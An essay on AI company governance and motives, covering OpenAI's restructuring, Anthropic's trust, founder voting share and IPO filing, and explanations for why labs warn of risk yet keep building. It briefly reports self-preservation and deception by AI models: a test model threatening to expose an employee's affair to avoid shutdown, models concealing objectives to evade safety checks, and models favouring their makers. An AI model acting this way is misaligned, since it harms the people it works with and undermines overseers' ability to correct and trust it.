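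A critic might say such structures give the board too much power. Fortune likened OpenAI's structure to an earlier one at Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream company, whose independent board could not easily be removed by its owner, Unilever, however much the board's decisions damaged Unilever. Because of one dispute, several American states sold pension fund holdings worth almost $1 billion. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, called the Ben & Jerry's arrangement "ill-considered" and had assumed that nobody would copy it. His objection implies that people who don't suffer the consequences of a decision may decide badly. The same reasoning applies to an AI company's managers, who suffer little if their product harms the public.

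### The 2025 conversion and Musk's lawsuit

By late 2024 OpenAI needed far more money, and investors wanted ordinary shares without a cap on returns. OpenAI planned to turn its subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. The plan originally would have ended the non-profit's control, but OpenAI dropped that part in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California, where it is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated. Both officials supervise charities and could have gone to court over the non-profit's assets.

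OpenAI completed the conversion on 28 October 2025. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company and Microsoft about 27%. The conversion also removed the cap. The attorneys general set conditions for not opposing the deal. The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. The foundation's safety committee can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. OpenAI must also tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to its governance.

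These terms are more precise than anything the 2023 board had, and state officials can enforce them. Their weakness is that the two boards consisted largely of the same people, so if the foundation wanted to remove the company's directors, it would mostly have to remove its own members. The conditions also can't keep staff from leaving. But the attorneys general have at least continued to watch the company. Rob Bonta, who negotiated California's terms, sued OpenAI about a year later over the Hugging Face breach.

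Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and given it tens of millions of dollars, had gone to court to stop the conversion, claiming that OpenAI's leaders had betrayed the charitable purpose of his gifts. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the conversion before a trial, and OpenAI completed it while the case was pending. A donor's lawsuit is a poor way to protect a mission, partly because it can come years after the gift. Musk also by then owned xAI, a competitor that would have gained if OpenAI had been unable to raise money. The attorneys general had no such interest and obtained their terms without a trial.

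### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

During the crisis at OpenAI, Anthropic's investors and customers asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. TIME reported that he told them it could not.

Anthropic, a public benefit corporation, designed a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees can elect and remove a majority of the company's directors through a special share called Class T. The company picked the first trustees, and serving trustees appoint their successors, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). Trustees must consult the company on certain important matters. They are supposed to have no financial interest in it, and to bring expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise.

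In 2023, OpenAI's directors were responsible for guarding its mission and could fire the CEO themselves. Anthropic's trustees would have to act through the board to remove Amodei, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. They would first have to replace enough directors to form a new majority, which would then have to vote him out. The extra step leaves more time to negotiate and makes a sudden crisis less likely, but it also makes the trust slow to act in an emergency, for example if a model were due for release the next morning.

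The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), by a lawyer who takes companies public, compares the seven drafts of Anthropic's prospectus. The first draft left control with the trust and gave the founders no special share. A later draft added a single Class F share, held by a company that seven of Anthropic's founders own. In Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, this share carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. The share pays nothing, so the founders' wealth comes from their ordinary shares.

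Financial Express calculates from the prospectus that those ordinary shares give each founder another 1.6% of the votes. If all seven voted the same way, they would have about 61% (50.1 + 7 × 1.6), leaving about 39% for everyone else, including Anthropic's other staff. The public buys Class A shares with one vote each. Some strategic partners hold Class N shares, which have no general vote. Employees other than the founders get Class E shares, which vote only on certain limited matters.

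The founders decide by majority how to vote the Class F share, so four of the seven can direct it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes. If they can't agree, its votes are split in the same proportion as everyone else's. For example, if one founder had left and the other six were evenly divided, a proposal backed by 70% of the votes outside the founders' block would also get 70% of the block, and would pass.

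| | OpenAI, November 2023 | OpenAI since October 2025 | Anthropic since November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses directors | The non-profit's own board | The OpenAI Foundation | The trust chooses most; the founders' share decides the rest |
| Investors' returns | Capped | No cap | No cap |
| What directors must weigh | The mission, with no duty to raise profits | Shareholders and the mission, but only the mission on safety and security | Shareholders, people the company affects, and its public purpose |
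| Who can enforce this in court | State attorneys general, through charity law | State attorneys general, through charity law and the agreed conditions | Shareholders with a large enough holding |

Delaware law lets shareholders sue if directors fail to properly balance shareholders' interests with those of others, but it gives no such right to the people the company affects. Anthropic's directors may therefore give up profit for safety, but outsiders who fear the company's products cannot sue under this law to make them do so.

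### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

Outside investors can't force Anthropic to sell a model that its founders want to hold back, because they can't outvote the Class F share or replace the directors whom the trust has chosen. Anthropic warns buyers that they can't change the outcome "regardless of how they vote", and says in its prospectus that its purpose may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities. A shareholder who sued would have to show more than lost profit, because directors are legally expected to weigh other interests too.

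The outcome is harder to predict if the trustees want to hold a model back and the founders do not. The trustees could ask the directors to intervene and replace those who refused. A board with a new majority could then order a delay or dismiss Amodei. But Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. The employees' power to do so presumably comes from their Class E shares. If he is right, Anthropic's staff could help defeat the trust by voting, and would risk much less than OpenAI's staff, who could defeat their board only by threatening to resign.

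Employees would not necessarily oppose caution. Some of Anthropic's employees signed the July letter asking for ways to slow AI development, and Google's staff objected to Project Maven. The protection the trust offers would depend on which side the staff took in a particular dispute. Trustees who feared losing a dispute might also never start one.

Before the prospectus came out, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not published the details. The prospectus has made the structure much easier to examine, but in *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, *Los Angeles Times* columnist Michael Hiltzik still found it unclear what would happen if trustees decided that the founders were no longer devoted to safety.

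The founders keep control until about three years after fewer than three of the seven remain with the company. This could take decades, because it depends on how long they stay. Each remaining founder has one vote, so control becomes more concentrated as founders leave. When three are left, two of them can direct the majority of votes, and during the final three years one or two founders might do so.

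Mowshowitz expects the trust, not the public, to control Anthropic once enough founders have gone. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board would also be split into three groups serving three-year terms. This would slow a takeover, because a buyer would need at least two annual elections to replace most of the directors, rather than one if the whole board stood for election every year. Even if someone else obtained the trust's own share, directors would still have to follow the rules on the company's public purpose.

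Much depends on who the trustees and directors are. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. *What could be more topical on the EAF* says that at least one director chosen by the trust had no visible focus on existential risk. The board's safety and risk committee has two members, Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. A drug executive knows a good deal about holding a product back until there is enough evidence to release it. But neither member has a background in AI research, so on technical questions they will have to rely on the managers they are supposed to oversee, or on outside evaluators such as METR.

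Anthropic has also used an exemption that slightly weakens its board's independence. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations but exempts companies with a controlling shareholder. Anthropic has put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario Amodei's sister, on the nominating committee.

### What Anthropic told investors

Unlike a blog post, a prospectus exposes a company to lawsuits from investors if it contains false statements. This seems to have had some effect. An early draft claimed "the fastest enterprise adoption of any technology in history", but the public version does not. The Legal 500's lawyer infers that staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American market regulator, asked for such cuts. The figures in the prospectus therefore deserve more trust than Anthropic's usual publicity.

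The warnings are weaker evidence of what the company believes, but some are unusually specific. Anthropic says its models do a growing share of its coding and research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could corrupt that work. It also says that models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result" (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A company gains nothing commercially by telling customers that it may be losing the ability to check its product. The warnings are also consistent with Anthropic's admission, after its summer incidents, that its pre-release tests had missed serious misalignment.

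Anthropic tells investors that its public statements about AI's dangers "may be used against us in litigation", and that its dispute with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts rule. Nolan also lists possible nationalisation among the political risks. A developer that warns the public and argues with the government about safety can therefore expect legal and political consequences. Anthropic had already told investors that safety measures could slow it relative to competitors.

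Mowshowitz pointed out a passage that is in tension with the calls for restraint. In his summary, Anthropic's core plan is to have its models improve their successors, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Amodei wants the law to set speed limits on that same process. Both statements could be sincere, since a company may think a race is dangerous and still expect to fail if it drops out. But a speed limit would interrupt the plan that buyers of the shares have paid for.

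He also thought Anthropic had played down its willingness to pay for safety. If he is right, the prospectus could mislead investors by making Anthropic look more commercial than it is, and those who believed it might feel cheated by a long pause.

In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Bhaskar Chakravorti (2026), dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, says that about 30% of the filing deals with risk. He objects that harms such as lost jobs and rogue agents appear only as possible costs to Anthropic. He compared the filing with his own register of 103 AI risks, many drawn from harm that has already happened. Anthropic mentions people's over-reliance on AI once, in passing, and never mentions the loss of professional skills that may follow.

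His complaint is partly about the form of the document, because a prospectus exists to warn investors. But it points to a real limit on what shareholders can do for safety. A shareholder can lose only the value of the shares, whether the company goes bankrupt or a catastrophe kills millions of people, so the share price can't reflect most of the harm. Anthropic warns that insurance may not cover the harm either, because a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what the whole industry is able to pay.

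### The pressure that votes cannot stop

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each on 18 November, and trading began the next day. Investors bought 980 million shares for $81.3 billion, of which about $79.4 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders, according to Hindustan Times.

The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* reports that a 2 November amendment to the prospectus also put the company's obligations at $895.4 billion. Anthropic expects to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion under arrangements with no fixed amount. The $417 billion mentioned at the start covers only computing that it has committed to rent since late 2025. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or $67.2 billion a year at that pace, so the $895.4 billion equals about 13.3 years of revenue.

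The risk from these commitments depends almost entirely on growth. Some of the contracts run for ten years. If the total payments were spread evenly over ten years, they would come to about $90 billion a year, a third more than Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter rate. The money from the share sale would cover less than one year of payments. But revenue grew by 45% in that quarter alone. If it kept growing at that rate for another year, it would more than quadruple to nearly $300 billion, and the total obligations would equal three years of revenue. Anthropic can afford its commitments as long as customers keep spending much more each year, so anything that interrupts growth, including a pause, is dangerous to it.

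New models drive that growth. Yeni Şafak reported from the prospectus that more than 80% of a recent quarter's revenue came from models under six months old. Customers tend to move to the newest model available. If Anthropic released nothing for six months, many would stay with the model they had unless a rival offered something better, so Anthropic would not necessarily lose that 80%. If the 80% share still held in the third quarter and a fifth of that spending went elsewhere, Anthropic would lose about $2.7 billion a quarter ($16.8 billion × 0.8 × 0.2). Anthropic is thus under pressure to release new models because customers switch quickly and rivals release better models quickly.

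Anthropic's growth slowed to 45% in the third quarter. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to customers' dislike of several Opus models and to the strength of OpenAI's Astra. He also mentions Fable's rules on keeping customers' data, which Anthropic had adopted to detect attacks. This safety measure may therefore have reduced its sales somewhat, though nobody has separated its effect from the others.

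Voting arrangements cannot protect a company from commercial pressure, because customers can leave and suppliers can demand payment whoever controls the board. Share prices matter even to managers whom shareholders cannot remove. Anthropic, for example, pays its staff partly in shares and may need to sell more of them to build data centres. OpenAI's investors also could not vote out its board in 2023, but the board had to reinstate Sam Altman as chief executive because its staff could go elsewhere.

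The founders have a personal stake in the share price. Each holds roughly 240 million shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price, and each sold shares worth about $280 million in the offering. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The pledge reduces their personal gain from a hasty release, but it leaves each with about $4 billion. It also gives them a reason to care about the value of the other $16 billion, since a fall in the price would mean less for charity.

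### Whether founder control protects caution

On the first day of trading, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as it needed to be confident that its systems "are safe and will remain under human control". The promise was broader than most reports of it, because it applied to training as well as release. He also argued that the new money made it easier to do the right thing. This argument has some merit, since a company with more than $200 billion in hand can survive a bad quarter that would ruin a smaller one.

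The case for the founders' share is that someone must be able to keep a promise to slow down. Slowing down costs money immediately, while its benefit, a disaster avoided, never appears in the accounts. Outside shareholders who could remove the managers would be tempted to do so during the first expensive delay. Anthropic calls its founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and their record gives this some support. They have worked together for years, left OpenAI together, and gave up a Pentagon contract when refusing looked very costly. Power is also less concentrated than at SpaceX, where Musk holds it. Anthropic described the arrangement on the first page, so nobody who bought the shares can claim to have been misled.

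Eleven days after trading began, Anthropic delayed its next model's training run by six weeks. Mowshowitz read the prospectus as saying that Anthropic did not intend to slow down alone, and by that reading the delay went slightly beyond what investors had been told to expect. A conventional board might have hesitated to announce it so soon after the largest share sale in history, but shareholders had had little time to organise opposition, and the shares were trading above the offer price. The delay shows that the founders were willing to act, though they might have been able to do so without 50.1% of the votes.

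Founder control also protects founders who are wrong. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, controls the company's shareholder votes. For years Meta resisted shareholders who tried to raise children's safety at its annual meetings, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about it, The Straits Times reports. These outside shareholders wanted more caution, but Zuckerberg's control kept them from getting it. Hiltzik's example is Google, whose founders had also kept control of the votes. Google went public with the motto "Don't be evil" and later paid a record civil penalty over its users' privacy.

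Hiltzik answered only "Maybe" when asked whether the public should be comforted that Anthropic's founders control its purpose. The answer depends on what those seven people will want in five or ten years and, after some of them leave, on what the remaining two or three will want. Chakravorti proposes a check that would not require changing who holds the votes. Anthropic would also publish a "Public Risk Statement" describing how its products harm people who never bought its shares and what has worked to prevent that harm. For instance, the statement would have to say who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it. The idea is plausible because Delaware already requires public benefit corporations to report on how they have served the people they affect. But Anthropic would write the statement itself, and Chakravorti says its present reports describe effort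 rather than results.

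## Competing explanations of the companies' conduct

Observers have offered four explanations for why frontier AI companies warn of catastrophe and keep building. The leaders may believe the warnings but be unable to leave the race. The warnings may be advertising. The companies may want rules that burden their competitors. Or the leaders may be sincere but have come to believe whatever lets them carry on. Several can be true at once, but each predicts something the others do not. How much restraint to expect from Anthropic's founders, or from Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg, depends on which are true.

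| Explanation | What to expect if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Race | Support for strict rules that bind the company and its rivals alike; costly refusals that don't hand a rival the lead | Opposition to such rules |
| Marketing | Warnings that cluster around launches and fundraising, and describe power more than defects | Warnings that drive customers away |
| Regulatory capture | Support for rules that cost small or open-model rivals more | Support for rules that burden only the largest developers |
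| Self-persuasion | Commitments that loosen as they begin to bind, for reasons the leaders believe | A company that stops at a limit it set earlier, despite a good excuse to continue |

### Leaders caught in a race

Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks the executives mean what they say. "Each of the CEOs of the main AI companies, I believe, wants to disarm," he said in February 2026, but none can do it "unilaterally". He thinks competitors would overtake a company that stopped, and its investors would dismiss the chief executive, according to Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*. Business Recorder's *AI ‘arms race’ risks human extinction, warns top computing expert* reports that some chief executives had told him so in private. Private remarks are better evidence than speeches because executives aren't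 using them to sell anything, although an executive may still want a prominent safety advocate to think well of him.

Russell's point about investors does not apply to every company. Shareholders can't dismiss Zuckerberg or Anthropic's founders, so at those companies the pressure has to come mainly from rivals, customers and suppliers. Musk has indicated that he joined the race because it would happen without him, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

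A leader in this position should welcome a rule that binds everyone. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) shows why with a mathematical model of two companies, one that creates a general-purpose model and one that adapts it to a particular use. Suitable minimum standards for both make the product safer and better than it would be without regulation, because they commit each company to doing its part. A weak standard for the adapting company alone can make the product less safe. So a company may sincerely want rules for itself. But the paper's findings also count against the request OpenAI, Microsoft and Google made in Brussels that the strictest duties fall on companies that apply the models.

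Companies risk little by asking for regulation in general. In a television interview in November 2025, Amodei said he was "deeply uncomfortable" that a few companies were making these decisions. When the interviewer asked who had elected him and Altman, he replied, "No one. Honestly, no one," Fortune (2025) reported. A company's response to a specific bill is a stronger test of whether it wants regulation. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, which would have bound them all at once. Their opposition is difficult to reconcile with Russell's account, unless they were mainly worried about a rival that California could not regulate.

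### Warnings as advertising

According to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, some unnamed people in Silicon Valley accuse Amodei of exaggerating AI's risks to help Anthropic's reputation and business. Amodei answered that some of his claims "just can be verified now" and that others depend on the future. In *AI Safety* (2024), Deepak P., a computer scientist at Queen's University Belfast, makes the related argument that companies and governments dominate the "hype" about safety, and that the label can give harmful systems "a veneer of safety". On this view, talk of danger makes a company look both powerful and responsible.

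If warnings are advertising, they should appear when a company has something to sell, but developers release models so often that timing alone is weak evidence. If a company launched something every four weeks, about 54% of warnings published on random days would fall within a week before or after a launch (15 of every 28 days). A company also has an innocent reason to describe a model's dangers on the day it releases the model. Fundraising is less frequent, so checking whether warnings coincide with it is a better test, but a warning such as Amodei's September 2026 essay can deter investors as well as attract them.

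The content of a warning may help explain why a company issued it. A model sounds valuable if it can break into a bank, but not if it turns on its user. After Anthropic published its safety report on Claude Opus 4, headlines said the model "will scheme" and had "resorted to blackmail" (Fortune, 2025). In the blackmail test, the model handled email for a fictional company, read that an employee was about to shut it down, and threatened to reveal his affair. That behavior would attract few business customers. But Anthropic also reported that almost all the popular rival models it tested had resorted to blackmail, and that Claude stopped after changes to the model, so even this disclosure could make Anthropic look better than its competitors.

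*Unmitigated?* (2026) reviewed what the world's largest companies publicly say about AI risks. Of the top 100, 32% acknowledged none, and developers of general-purpose AI acknowledged the most. Companies mainly mentioned discrimination, fraud, weapons and cyberattacks, and rarely mentioned misalignment. The marketing explanation would predict this choice of risks, but most large companies do not build AI models and may know little about misalignment.

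A company can also be frank about catastrophe but less frank about its own failings. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) found that models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI discuss their own makers' controversies more favourably than other models do. Chance would produce a result this strong less than once in 100,000 times. After reading about a customer who had waited over a month for Anthropic to resolve a billing problem, one model advised the user not to change anything significant about their relationship with the company. The bias could have arisen by accident in training, and the result doesn't show that anyone intended it.

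Amodei has given both a moral and a practical reason for speaking openly about risk. In August 2026 he said that "honesty is the right thing on the merits" and that for public trust it "may in fact be better" than the alternative (quoted in Fortune, 2026). If he is right, a sincere executive and a calculating one would say the same things about risk.

### Bootleggers, Baptists and regulatory capture

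In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that established companies often seek strict regulation, such as licences, because it keeps newcomers out. Wei, Ezell and colleagues use a broader definition of regulatory capture in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*. Under their definition, a policy must both go against the public interest and result from the industry's influence on policymakers. A law that companies have weakened can therefore count as capture, but a bad law that they did nothing to bring about does not, and neither does a good law that they lobbied for.

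Bruce Yandle, an economist and former executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, explained why rules that serve an industry can also win public support. In his example, Baptists wanted to ban Sunday sales of alcohol for moral reasons. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, wanted the same ban because it gave them a day without legal competition. Politicians could please both groups while talking only about morals.

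In Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, Yandle applies the idea to Altman's 2023 call for licences. The appeal to protect humanity "may well be altruistic", he writes, but OpenAI could gain by helping to set standards that everyone else must meet. He also fears that AI companies will learn each other's plans while working with regulators, and then behave like a cartel. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024) likewise calls licensing "impractical and anti-competitive", though it supports technical standards and a dedicated regulator.

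Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, holds that AI incumbents often write the rules they live under, according to the institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence*. The institute also writes that alliances between an industry and campaigners "need not be cynical", because people in the industry may share the campaigners' concerns. Smaller firms bear the heavier cost whether or not that concern is sincere, so proof of an executive's sincerity would not refute the capture explanation.

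Yandle's story fits open models better than it fits the state laws on catastrophic risk, which mostly spare start-ups. Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off for everyone in one evening, but Meta can't recall a copy of Llama that someone has downloaded. A legal duty to keep control of a model after release would therefore be easy for Anthropic to meet and would make open release almost impossible. According to Fortune (2025), Amodei has called the argument over open source a "red herring" because large language models are opaque even to people who can download them. He also wants limits on distillation and on chip sales to China, which would hold back Chinese makers of free models. His reasons concern security, but his company would also benefit, so he could be both a Baptist and a bootlegger in Yandle's terms.

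### What research on industry influence has found

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with policy experts from government, universities and civil society, mostly in the United States. None worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Most feared that the industry would obtain weak rules or none, and the use of policy against competitors came up in only three interviews. An economist said that fears of regulatory barriers to entry make little sense for "billion-dollar training runs", presumably because the price of training already keeps newcomers out. Another expert thought developers had too little commercial success to be worth protecting, which was a fair point in early 2024 but is no longer true.

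The most common concern, raised in 15 of the 17 interviews, was agenda-setting, or influencing which problems and solutions officials discuss. Direct advocacy came up in 13 and influence over academic research in 10. The experts disagreed about why companies sometimes ask for regulation. One thought some companies sincerely put public safety first. A former congressional staffer thought large companies wanted to turn their existing practices into law, which would cost them little and require their competitors to match them. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 is consistent with both views, since it already had a safety framework. OpenAI also had one but opposed the bill at first, which fits neither view well.

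Wei and colleagues also write that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. If that is still true, it counts against the race explanation, because a leader who wants a binding rule has no reason to oppose it in private. However, most interviewees did not believe that US policy had been captured. The sample was small and not random, the questions covered only harmful influence, and people outside a company can see its lobbying better than its motives.

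Lobbying records also do not reveal the companies' motives. Wei and colleagues cite a count showing that the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% in 2023, and that industry hired 85% of them. This shows how much companies care about the rules, but a company would hire lobbyists whether it was trying to escape a race or handicap its rivals.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), looked for signs of capture in 100 news articles. Researchers had picked 25 for discussion, and the other 75 were Reuters reports published around the time of three international AI summits. They found 249 instances of 27 tactics, including lobbying, exaggerated claims about technology and disregard for existing law. The arguments that most often accompanied these tactics were that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) and that it is red tape (15).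 Companies that wanted strict rules to shut out competitors would be unlikely to argue this way, so the results fit capture through weak rules better than Yandle's version.

The count of 249 is rough. Two people read each article independently, and at first they chose exactly the same tactics for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They then settled their differences by discussion. The categories are also very broad. A company that plays down a risk can be counted as "undermining risks", and one that stresses safety without doing enough about it can be counted as "ethics washing". Birhane and colleagues call their work descriptive, so it can't show that any tactic changed a law.

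*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. It tested for information capture, in which companies gain control over a decision by supplying large amounts of complex technical material. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. The paper concludes that public comments alone give little support to information capture. This finding does not cover private meetings, where a company may be more persuasive. The paper also repeats the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's warning that a rule can match one group's wishes without that group having captured the regulator.

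### How sincere people can come to believe what suits them

AI companies could fill with people who honestly believe they should keep building, because of who founds them and who stays. *The Closing Window* (2026) says that company leadership "is selected for believing in the upside" of advanced AI. Suppose 1,000 people could found an AI company, and 50 of them think that building it is the safest course. If only those 50 go ahead, every founder will be sincere, even if the other 950 are right. Selection continues after the founding because staff who lose faith in a company tend to leave it, as the Amodeis and later Jan Leike left OpenAI.

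The other process is motivated reasoning, in which people judge evidence less critically when it supports the conclusion they want. *The Closing Window* predicts that leaders will see "enormous personal reward" in continuing, even if this is risky for the world. Most evidence about AI risk is ambiguous enough to allow this bias. When a test doesn't settle whether a model is dangerous, someone with shares, colleagues and ten years of work in the company may sincerely find the reassuring interpretation more convincing.

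If this explanation is right, companies will keep their promises until doing so requires a sacrifice. At a Council on Foreign Relations event, Amodei said of Anthropic's commitments that "so far, fingers crossed", they "have held up pretty well". Anthropic's models were still at ASL-2 then, so the commitments had required little of the company. It has since loosened several of them. The changes should follow rivals' progress if Anthropic was responding to a race, and should come as its own models approach a limit if its leaders were persuading themselves. Both seem to have happened. Anthropic justified the February 2026 rewrite largely by what competitors would do. But when it narrowed its security standard in May 2025, days before its first ASL-3 release, it argued that few employees could steal the weights, which would have been just as true a year earlier.

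If honest revisions were equally likely to loosen or tighten a policy, five in a row would all loosen it by chance only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). Anthropic's record is more mixed, since it also added higher thresholds and more outside review. New policies may need loosening more often than tightening, because companies write them before they have any experience with them.

This explanation is hard to disprove, because its supporters can dismiss any argument for building as a rationalisation. It can also apply to the critics, since a campaigner whose donations depend on public alarm may overrate the danger just as sincerely. It is most useful as a reason to distrust a company's judgement in its own case, however honest its leaders are.

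### Tobacco and oil companies

For decades, cigarette makers told the public that nobody had proved smoking caused cancer, although their own scientists had evidence that it did. Exxon's scientists predicted global warming while the company stressed the uncertainties in public. Critics of AI companies often cite these cases, and some of the methods are similar. Tobacco companies manipulated information and used pre-emption against stricter laws, according to research cited by Birhane and colleagues. Oil companies endowed university posts and advised on courses, while AI companies pay for academic research and sponsor conferences, including ones on the harms of AI. *The Closing Window* cites a report that an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site to discredit its critics.

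The comparison with tobacco and oil companies fails on the central point, because those companies denied harms they had good evidence for, while AI leaders warn of a catastrophe that has not happened and that they can't prove will happen. A company that only wanted to avoid regulation and lawsuits would do better to keep quiet, since such warnings give legislators a reason to regulate and plaintiffs something to quote in court.

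An AI company also loses fewer customers by warning about its product than a cigarette maker would have. Smokers who believe that cigarettes cause cancer have a personal reason to stop, but a business does not endanger itself by using a model to write software, even if it believes the model could help terrorists. It may also take the warning as a sign that the model is very capable.

The comparison with tobacco companies is stronger for less dramatic harms. *Brainrot* (2026) argues that addiction to AI and the loss of skills through relying on it get too little attention, partly because company-led initiatives influence which risks count as important. Both harms come from heavy use of the product, so a seller has the most reason to play them down, and it can do so even while warning of extinction. To find out whether a company does this, researchers would have to compare what it knows about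 its customers' habits with what it tells the public.

### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Most of the disputed conduct is likely under several explanations. Suppose, for illustration, that a sincere company has a 90% chance of publishing a warning and a purely commercial one has an 80% chance. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should raise the probability of sincerity only to 53% (0.9 ÷ 1.7) after a warning. If the sincere company has a 30% chance of refusing a large contract on principle and the commercial one has a 10% chance, a refusal should raise the probability from 50% to 75% (0.3 ÷ 0.4). Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is therefore stronger evidence of sincerity than its essays are. Its decision to withhold Mythos Preview is evidence of intermediate strength, because it also brought the company publicity.

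People within a company can also have different motives. Its researchers may be frightened while its sales staff see an opportunity and its lobbyists want fewer rules. Over a thousand AI workers signed the July 2026 letter on pacing, which is good evidence that the concern is widespread among staff, but it does little to explain why executives back or oppose a particular bill.

Internal documents could do more than further public statements to show which explanations are right. Most information about the AI industry's influence is not public, which is partly why Wei and colleagues chose interviews. Lawsuits against tobacco companies in the 1990s brought out internal papers that showed what executives knew when they denied the danger. California's suit against OpenAI, the subscribers' antitrust suit and the FTC's investigation could all produce similar records.

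Such records would look different under each explanation. If leaders are caught in a race, they should privately rate the danger about as high as they do in public, and discuss how to get rivals to stop. If the warnings are marketing, the records should show communications staff choosing which dangers to mention, or executives privately dismissing risks they had described as grave. If the companies are seeking regulatory capture, their lobbying memos should discuss what a proposed rule would cost competitors. However, lawyers on each side quote the passages that suit them, and executives who expect a lawsuit write carefully.

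Self-persuasion would be the hardest to find, because people at the company would believe what they wrote. It might show up if staff kept raising a concern and managers found a new reason each time why it did not apply. A better test would be for a company to write down, before it trains a model, which result would make it stop, and to let outsiders with no stake in the company judge whether that result had occurred. If the outsiders repeatedly saw a danger that the company's staff did not, self-persuasion would be a likely cause. METR's reviewers at Anthropic now have enough access to make part of that comparison.
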